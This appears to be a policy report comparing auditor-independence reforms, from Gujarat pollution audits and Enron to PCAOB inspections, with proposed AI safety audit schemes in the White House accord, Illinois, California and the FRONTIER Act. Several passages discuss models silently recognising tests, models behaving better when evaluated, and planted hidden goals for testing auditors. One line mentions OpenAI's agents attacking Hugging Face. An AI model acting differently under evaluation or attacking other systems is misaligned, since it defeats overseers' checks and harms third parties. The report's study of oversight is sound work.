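Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator approved random allocation, a set fee and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. The factories pay the fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues observed their own version for only two years, and warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

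India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that the rules don't require anyone to publish the reports, and that a government officer's findings override the auditor's if they conflict. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research organisation in New Delhi, complains that audit findings have rarely been public in three decades. Better incentives for auditors help the public only indirectly if nobody outside the regulator reads the reports.

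### Enron and the reform of US company audits

The United States took a different approach to the audit of company accounts. It improved the supervision of auditors but left the client paying.

Enron, an energy company in Texas, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using off-balance-sheet partnerships to hide debt and inflate profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, so Andersen risked losing a lot of income if it objected. Its staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its business.

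The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. It also requires independent directors on the company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator.

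A company can still keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory rotation, which Congress did not adopt. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation alone would not have been enough, but a new firm might find its predecessor's mistakes.

The Act had no comparison group like the 240 factories under the old rules, so its effect is hard to measure. The most widely used evidence on audit quality is the PCAOB's deficiency rate. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and count those in which the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. Flook reports in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the rate for the four largest firms was 8% in the 2025 inspections, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Deloitte and EY each had 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The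 next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had 34% and 33%.

### What a deficiency rate measures

A deficiency does not necessarily mean that a company's accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64 but reports no finding that Deloitte's opinion was incorrect in any of them. In one, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue.

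The rate also isn't an estimate for all of a firm's audits, because inspectors chose 48 of the 64 mainly for their risk. They chose 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four. The inspections covered only part of each audit. All three deficient audits were among those chosen for risk, so none of the 12 random ones had a deficiency. But even if 22% of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include no deficient audits about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

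The PCAOB warns that its inspection results are not necessarily comparable over time or among firms. Its inspectors have only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to the company's books or managers. Their work is closer to checking whether a pollution auditor filled in the form properly and kept the laboratory receipts than to measuring the pollution again, as the re-checkers did in Gujarat.

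### Better audits or a weaker inspector

People who follow the PCAOB disagree about why the rate fell so fast. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, interprets the fall as a sign of meaningful progress by firms, but adds that inspection reports do not assess a firm comprehensively.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that so large a fall between 2024 and 2025 had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14–17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then the SEC, and the law keeps these challenges secret. The four firms' reports all had the same date the year before, but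 this time the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. The post suggests that some firms got findings removed, but describes this as speculation.

The calculation rules out luck but not a change in how inspectors chose or judged the audits. Deloitte had 48 risk-based and 12 random selections in both years, but inspectors could have picked easier audits within the risk-based group. Some evidence also suggests that the improvement was real. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* quotes George Botic, then the acting chair, as already certain that the rates would come down again, before the new chair took over in February 2026. Thomson Reuters also gives a rate of 12% for 2020, which makes 8% look less extraordinary. Still, the rate more than doubled in two years and then fell by two thirds in another two, so it may depend on the inspectors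 as much as on the auditors.

The inspectors still find faults elsewhere. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports deficiencies in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. But the suspicion is about the largest and most influential firms, and outsiders can't resolve it without seeing the draft findings. METR published both versions of its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and listed the issues it had dropped. An inspector of AI auditors could do the same, with redactions where necessary.

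### Re-checks without an agreed instrument

In Gujarat, auditors and re-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, and nobody disputed what the readings meant. Interpretability, by contrast, has no agreed instrument. For example, Anthropic's probe and verbalizer agreed only weakly about when Mythos Preview thought it was being tested. If an auditor reported a rate of 3% and a re-checker reported 9%, the gap could come from a lenient auditor or from differences between their tools.

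Over many re-checks, honest differences should average out and leniency should not. Suppose an auditor shades each result by δ percentage points, and the differences between two honest teams have a standard deviation of σ points. After re-checks of *n* separate audits, the average difference has a standard error of σ/√n. The shading reaches two standard errors when

n = (2σ/δ)².

In an invented example where δ is 2, one re-check is enough if σ is 1, but 25 are needed if σ is 5. At Gujarat's re-check rate of 20%, 25 re-checks would require 125 audits. Four developers that each released three models a year would need more than ten years to produce that many, even if one auditor did all the work. A noisier instrument requires more re-checks, and a small market takes longer to supply them. Four companies would also be too few to reveal the clustering just below the limit that exposed the Gujarat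 auditors.

Paying auditors for accuracy is therefore the hardest part of the reform to copy. It would reward auditors for agreeing with the re-checker, so they would have good reason to use the re-checker's probe. If that probe were wrong, the auditors would repeat its errors, and their agreement would make the wrong results look well supported.

One way to keep re-checks is for the auditor and re-checker to agree in advance on the model version, prompts, tool and scoring rules, so that the re-checker can repeat the calculation. This would catch an invented or selectively reported number, but not a tool that gives the wrong answer every time.

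Testing the auditor would help show whether its passes can be trusted. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered re-checks a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution varies without anyone changing it. Rahman's method may suit interpretability better, because researchers can already plant a hidden goal in a model. An oversight body could give auditors a mixture of models with and without planted goals, without saying which is which. If an auditor regularly passes models with planted goals, its other passes mean little, whatever tools it used. However, the developer might have to train the test models, and would then need to hide which ones they are from an auditor it talks to every day.

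### Random assignment and central payment in a small market

In the first year of the trial, Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories. Only a handful of companies would buy audits of frontier models, so losing one client could ruin an auditor. There is some evidence from credit ratings that the risk of losing business affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

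Random assignment would still help, since an auditor could not win a developer's next audit by being lenient. But with only three qualified auditors in the draw, a developer could expect to meet all of them and offer them other contracts or jobs. The draw would have to exclude auditors with ties to that developer, which might leave nobody. Yearly draws would also waste effort, because auditors need time to learn a developer's internal tools. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books. For AI developers, a single non-renewable term of several years that the developer could not end early would make sense.

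Central payment is the easiest feature to apply to AI audits, because it doesn't depend on an agreed measuring instrument or a large number of clients. Developers could pay a levy that a public body sets and passes on to auditors. The levy has to be high enough to pay for measurements. Reading a developer's documents is much cheaper than building an independent verbalizer, so auditors who compete on price will tend to just read the documents.

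Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but needs them to keep granting access. A central fund would not remove this dependence, so auditors would also need a right to access that the developer could not withdraw.

Reputation can give auditors a reason to be honest, since a small number of well-known auditors would each have a lot to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but they think recent US history shows that this is not enough without regulatory oversight. Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms, and its reputation did not prevent its audit failures at Enron.

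### Five questions for any audit scheme

Five questions help to judge whether audit schemes, including those in current AI laws and bills, deal with these conflicts or only move them elsewhere.

1. Who selects the auditor? This includes whoever draws up the shortlist. A developer that can reject candidates on security grounds still has much of the choice.
2. Who pays? The answer should cover free model access, consulting work and the prospect of a job, as well as the fee. It should also say whether the fee covers independent measurements.
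3. Who re-checks the work, and do they measure again or only read the file? If the re-checker withdraws a finding after a complaint, the public should be able to learn that this happened.
4. Who can dismiss the auditor? A developer can achieve the same result by not renewing a contract, cutting off access or vetoing publication. US companies can change auditors, but they have to tell investors and disclose certain disagreements.
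5. What happens after a false pass, when an auditor approves a claim that turns out to be wrong? Gujarat's regulator could strike off the firm and void its reports on other factories. The PCAOB can fine firms, but its use of this power varies with its leadership. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 auditing cases that the board finalised in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

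No one can punish a false pass until someone discovers it. Discovery took about ten days in Gujarat, but at Enron it came only with the company's bankruptcy. Researchers might discover a wrong interpretability result only when they have better tools, and by then the developer may have retired the model. Auditors should require the developer to keep the exact weights, prompts and transcripts for several years, so that someone else can repeat the test.

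## Auditors the company hires: the White House accord, Illinois and California

The two newest American schemes, a White House accord and an Illinois law, let AI developers choose their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. The accord is voluntary, with close deadlines and very little detail. The Illinois law requires annual audits, but the first ones are not due until 2028.

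### Six companies and a deadline of 31 December

The September 2026 accord, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, contained four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on a timetable with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Under the timetable, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

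The pledges are voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for missing these dates. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

The commitment to hire an auditor sets no minimum for what the auditor sees, what qualifications it needs or what the public learns. A company could meet it by giving a specialist laboratory access to its model's activations or by paying an accounting firm to read its policies. The auditors also arrive a month before the companies' own standards are due, so they may at first have nothing to audit against. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American outlet Semafor, the parties have not fully defined which "key areas" the new internal controls must monitor. Until they do, it is unclear whether those areas include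 interpretability claims.

Still, the accord should put six competitors under contract with an outside auditor a year before any American law requires it. The contracts could be useful if the companies publish their terms.

### The annual audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These companies must publish a safety framework covering matters such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled substantially on earlier laws in California and New York, which reserve their heaviest duties for developers with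 more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Under a new requirement, a company must hire an independent third party to carry out an audit every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer.

Law firms disagree about how much the auditor must cover. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* takes the same view. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The quoted words support the narrower reading. Under the broader one, the auditor would also check the company's release reports and incident reports, where a claim about a model's inner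 workings might appear. Under either reading, the auditor determines whether the company complied, or "substantially" complied, with a legal duty. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to make sure that staff follow its rules.

Illinois requires companies to give auditors more access than METR had a right to. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that auditors get unredacted materials, subject to security protocols, whereas METR saw such materials because Anthropic invited it. But access to unredacted documents is not the same as access to activations or an interface for steering the model, and an auditor who needs those may have to argue that it can't answer the compliance question without them.

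The independence rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest. A company may not hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again the next year, as the Gujarat factories could.

According to Greenberg Traurig, the company must post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It must send the same two documents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, so the officials get the redacted report too. Morrison Foerster adds that the company must keep the redacted information for five years. This helps if a dispute comes up later, because someone can go back and read what was removed. It helps much less with an interpretability result, which nobody can repeat without the weights, prompts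 and transcripts.

The attorney general enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the companies closest to the frontier take in far more. A published finding of non-compliance would probably worry them more than the fine.

### California dropped the audit and kept the disclosure

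California's law is a year older. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators removed that requirement and several others to address opponents' concerns. The final law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the developer is free to use them very little.

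According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. The report supports this approach but acknowledges that California needs more people who can evaluate AI systems.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which bears on interpretability claims more directly than a compliance audit does. The definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, so a claim that a model has no hidden aims could fall under the ban. However, the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It is aimed at deception, but interpretability claims are more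 likely to be wrong because of honest mistakes. The exemption would usually cover a team that trusted a noisy probe, for example.

### A bill to station evaluators inside companies

Events in the summer of 2026 showed the weakness of relying on disclosure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. The companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about these incidents.

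On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. The bill would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* adds that the state's emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

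The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He strongly endorses it, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems.

AB 1 is the only one of these schemes in which the developer doesn't pick the evaluator. That removes the most obvious reason for leniency, though Gujarat's reform also changed who paid the auditors and had someone re-check their work.

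For an auditor, working on the premises matters as much as independence. An auditor who arrives once a year sees only the analyses the company kept. An embedded evaluator could be there when researchers choose the probe, the layer and the threshold, and could notice if the company discarded nineteen versions of a measurement before putting the twentieth in a system card. No other arrangement in California or Illinois gives an outsider a good chance of noticing those discarded versions.

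It also creates a different conflict, because people who work beside a team for months come to like its members and adopt its assumptions, and may hope to join it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Embedded evaluators would need these periods more than visiting auditors do, and would also need to be rotated regularly.

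### Auditing compliance and auditing a claim

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that Illinois is the first American government to require that someone other than an AI company check its safety claims. But they describe a narrower audit, in which an outside party examines whether the company followed its safety plan. A company can follow its plan exactly and still publish an incorrect measurement.

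Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's safety claims and, as a separate job, to evaluate its practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Illinois clearly requires only part of the second job.

Take Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview silently recognised tests in 6.5% of turns. Whether a compliance audit gets as far as this number depends on what the company's safety framework does with it. Here are three sentences that a framework might contain, all invented:

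- "Before release, we assess the model's alignment, using interpretability methods among others."
- "We do not release a model that shows unverbalized evaluation awareness more than 10% of the time."
- "We rely on a measurement of evaluation awareness only after an outside party has estimated its rates of false alarms and missed cases."

If the company promised only to make an assessment, the auditor checks for a dated report, the names of the staff who wrote it and some sign that managers read it before the release. If the auditor finds these, the company passes whether the true figure is 6.5%, 2% or 40%.

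The 10% limit requires the auditor to check a figure but doesn't specify which one. Mythos Preview passes at 6.5% if the auditor counts turns, but fails if the auditor counts conversations, almost 29% of which contained some unverbalized awareness. It also fails by turns if the auditor includes the ambiguous ones, which add 9.4% and bring the total to 15.9%. An auditor deciding whether the company complied would probably accept the company's own unit unless the framework ruled it out. All of these figures come from the same verbalizer, so the auditor could spend weeks on how to count without checking whether the verbalizer's sentences are true of the model.

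Only the promise about outside estimates makes the compliance audit a check of the science. To confirm that the company kept it, the auditor has to find the estimates and judge their quality, which calls for tests using models with planted answers, random steering directions and fresh prompts. Under these laws, the audit includes this check only if the developer chooses to put such a promise in writing.

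Developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because an auditor can catch them breaking a precise promise, while a promise to "consider" a risk is very hard to break. An annual audit could therefore make frameworks vaguer. Ziosi's report identifies how detailed a framework has to be as one of the choices for California, and regulators there and in Illinois could refuse to accept vague ones.

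A framework can also depend on an interpretability result without mentioning it. Suppose a framework requires a company to show that the risk of sabotage is low, and the company relies on behavioural tests to show this. If the model often recognises those tests, they are weaker evidence than they look. An auditor who asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion would soon arrive at the 6.5% figure, but one who asked only whether the company had run the tests would not. METR's review of Opus 4.6 raised evaluation awareness because METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

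Compliance audits are still useful. Companies sometimes fail to do what they say they do, usually by accident. A competent compliance auditor would find mistakes like the wrong answer that Anthropic first gave METR about its training. The auditor would also push the company to keep proper records, which a later audit of the claim itself would need.

Another California bill of 7 December comes closer to auditing a claim. Newsweek reports that SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker, would make developers publish monthly figures, subject to independent verification, for how they divide their computing resources among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The verifier would check a number, regardless of what the company's framework says about it. However, people agree on how to measure computing time, even if they might argue about what counts as reducing risks, while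 they have no agreed way to measure what a model silently believes.

### AI Assurance Levels

Journalists will call all of these arrangements audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell deep audits from shallow ones. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation.

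They published the scale in January 2026, before Anthropic reported the 6.5% figure, so the last column below is an extrapolation.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended for | What it might mean for the 6.5% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Matches the best of current practice; depends heavily on what the company provides | All frontier AI, as a starting point | Reads Anthropic's account, asks questions and perhaps repeats the calculation |
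| AAL-2 | Has more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal | Examines the raw transcripts and experiment logs, and tries new prompts |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | Nobody yet; companies at the frontier should run pilots | Measures the tool's error rates independently and compares its results with other methods |
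| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Nobody yet; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 | Shows that Anthropic did not switch models or hide contrary results |

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so a rule requiring every frontier developer to reach it would be a real improvement for most developers, even though it sounds like a minimum.

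An audit under the Illinois law is hard to place on the scale. It covers a company's procedures, which resembles the breadth of AAL-2, and the auditor has a right to unredacted materials. But if the auditor mostly reads those materials and checks that the required steps took place, the audit relies on the company's statements about the model as much as an AAL-1 audit does. For an interpretability claim, a typical hired audit is likely to provide AAL-1 at most. It may provide less if the auditor doesn't assess whether the evidence is sufficient, which METR did in its reviews. The White House accord sets no minimum depth for audits, so nobody can place them on the scale until the companies disclose what they bought.

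The scale grades the depth of an audit, not the auditor's independence, so an auditor that the company chose and paid could truthfully report AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues address independence separately. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company. A reader would need to know how independent the auditor was as well as the level of the audit.

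A single level can also hide an uneven audit. An auditor might examine a company's cybersecurity in depth but accept its interpretability results without checking them. Brundage and colleagues ask for reports to state their scope alongside the level, which helps, but a company may quote only the level in a press release. A separate level for each important claim would be harder to misuse.

Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or could sell them, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in a growing market for audits. That interest does not obviously bias the scale, which rates current work, including their own, at the bottom.

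### A profession that does not exist yet

Malackowski and Malackowski object that Illinois has ordered an audit that nobody is set up to perform. The Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It provides for no auditor licence or registry, and no board to discipline bad auditors. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written framework but would have to learn the technical material. Specialist AI evaluators have the technical expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would examine.

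The writers think the Act forbids such relationships. That seems too strong, because by their own account the Act prohibits a shared financial interest, and a joint research project may not involve one. Free access to models is a harder case because it is worth a lot of money to an evaluator. A cautious lawyer might advise against hiring an evaluator that depends on such access.

The two founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from the profession they are calling for, but the history they describe is still useful. Underwriters Laboratories opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted that their goods were safe. In their account, whenever a new technology arrives, someone works out how to measure it, a profession forms around the measurement, and then the market trusts the result. By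 that reasoning, auditors of framework compliance could be ready fairly soon, but auditors of interpretability claims would be trying to form a profession before anyone had agreed on the measurement.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified for the bills, explains how they fit together in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for private verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law.

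The register's usefulness for interpretability will depend on the standards and on whether the working groups require auditors to pass tests with planted problems. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. Johnson also reports that lawmakers are still learning about the job's difficulties, including conflicts of interest and the problem of auditing a technology that people can use for almost anything.

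### Whether audits can keep pace with models

Annual audits suit financial accounts better than AI models. If a developer releases a new model every four months, the first model of the year will have two successors before the year ends, and the audit report will come later still. By then, even a correct finding about the first model may be of little use to customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

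They propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would track whatever changes daily. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met.

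Software could easily repeat the evaluation awareness measurement on every new model. But the measurement's false-alarm and miss rates may change whenever the developer retrains the model or the verbalizer, and estimating them again takes people and time. An automated system could therefore keep publishing up-to-date figures after the evidence for their accuracy was out of date. The lapse rule would help if it covered the error rates as well as the figure. The developer then could not quote a measurement for a new model until somebody had estimated its error rates again.

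Audit methods may also lag because developers keep changing their interpretability tools, as Anthropic did between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. An outside auditor who learns the tools from the developer will usually be a version behind. This is a good reason to use embedded evaluators, who would learn new tools as the developer built them. It is also a reason for auditors to draw modest conclusions, and a law could require them to report "we cannot tell" as a finding when the evidence is unclear. An auditor who can only choose between compliant and non-compliant will tend to choose compliant in such cases, especially if the company is paying.

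Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced. For three years after it passed, the act would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress enacted it in early 2027, and courts decided that compulsory audits regulate model development, Illinois would lose the audits due in 2028 and 2029, and California could not enforce AB 1 until 2030.

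## Auditors the government licenses: the FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have required large developers to hire private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed by the director of CAISI, a government AI centre. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

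The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

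### Two kinds of audit

The bill places heavier duties on bigger companies, and each row adds to the duties in the rows above it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
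| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor needs no licence and checks whether the company substantially complied with its own framework. An IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other safety practices are good enough.

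Parshall (2026) estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* that about five companies are very large. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out a gap. A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion before selling anything would have only the duties in the first row. King would change the bill so that passing either threshold is enough. He would also let the government lower the 10²⁶ limit, which the bill only lets it raise, in case developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

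### What counts as good enough

An IVO must decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

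Write *B* for the expected benefits, *L* for the harm from a catastrophe and *p* for its probability. On the simplest reading, the company passes if

B > p·L.

Suppose the expected benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm (both invented figures). If *p* is 1%, the expected harm is $5 billion and the company passes. If *p* is 3%, the expected harm is $15 billion and it fails.

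Silent awareness of being tested matters because estimates of *p* depend partly on behavioural tests, and *p* will look too small if a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. An IVO would therefore have a reason to examine Anthropic's 6.5% figure even if Anthropic's safety framework did not include it.

The standard is also generous, since in the example it tolerates a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the companies themselves would weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model. An IVO could criticise the company's analysis, but the company wouldn't need the IVO's approval to release the model.

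### One assessment, from licence to publication

An organisation that wants to become an IVO applies to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application includes a plan describing its methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that companies correct problems, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary can consult expert panels.

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. If this test is taken literally, no auditor could meet it, because an audit can't ensure that a model is safe. The test could also discourage interpretability work. The Under Secretary could reject a plan because it includes a probe with unknown error rates, and applicants could avoid that risk by proposing only familiar behavioural tests. However,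 an IVO can lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, which gives it some reason to adopt newer tools. The Under Secretary could encourage interpretability work by accepting experimental methods if IVOs measure and report the methods' error rates.

The company then hires a licensed IVO of its choice. On request, the company must give the IVO timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information it reasonably needs. The company can set security rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Requiring the IVO to work on the company's premises or in a secure enclave could qualify. The bill lets companies stop a compliance auditor from taking notes, but it has no such provision for IVOs. A company would struggle to show that a ban on notes was narrowly tailored. The IVO's report must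 describe any significant limits on its access.

At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. In 2026 Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but under this bill a company couldn't keep a finished report from the government. The company might still see a draft and persuade the IVO to drop an objection, because the bill has no rule about drafts. The Under Secretary could require IVOs to disclose such changes, as METR did.

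The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later determines that a favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplementary report.

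The company itself can redact text where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or privacy, but it must describe and justify the redactions. A probe that screens a model's activations for dangerous behaviour is a risk-prevention mechanism, so readers may learn little about how it works or how often it fails.

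The Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether to allow the redaction, and can read the full report in private. Neither the IVO nor an outside researcher has a right to request this review. The report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The Secretary can suspend any frontier developer's model, but the duty to refer applies only to IVOs, which assess about five of those developers.

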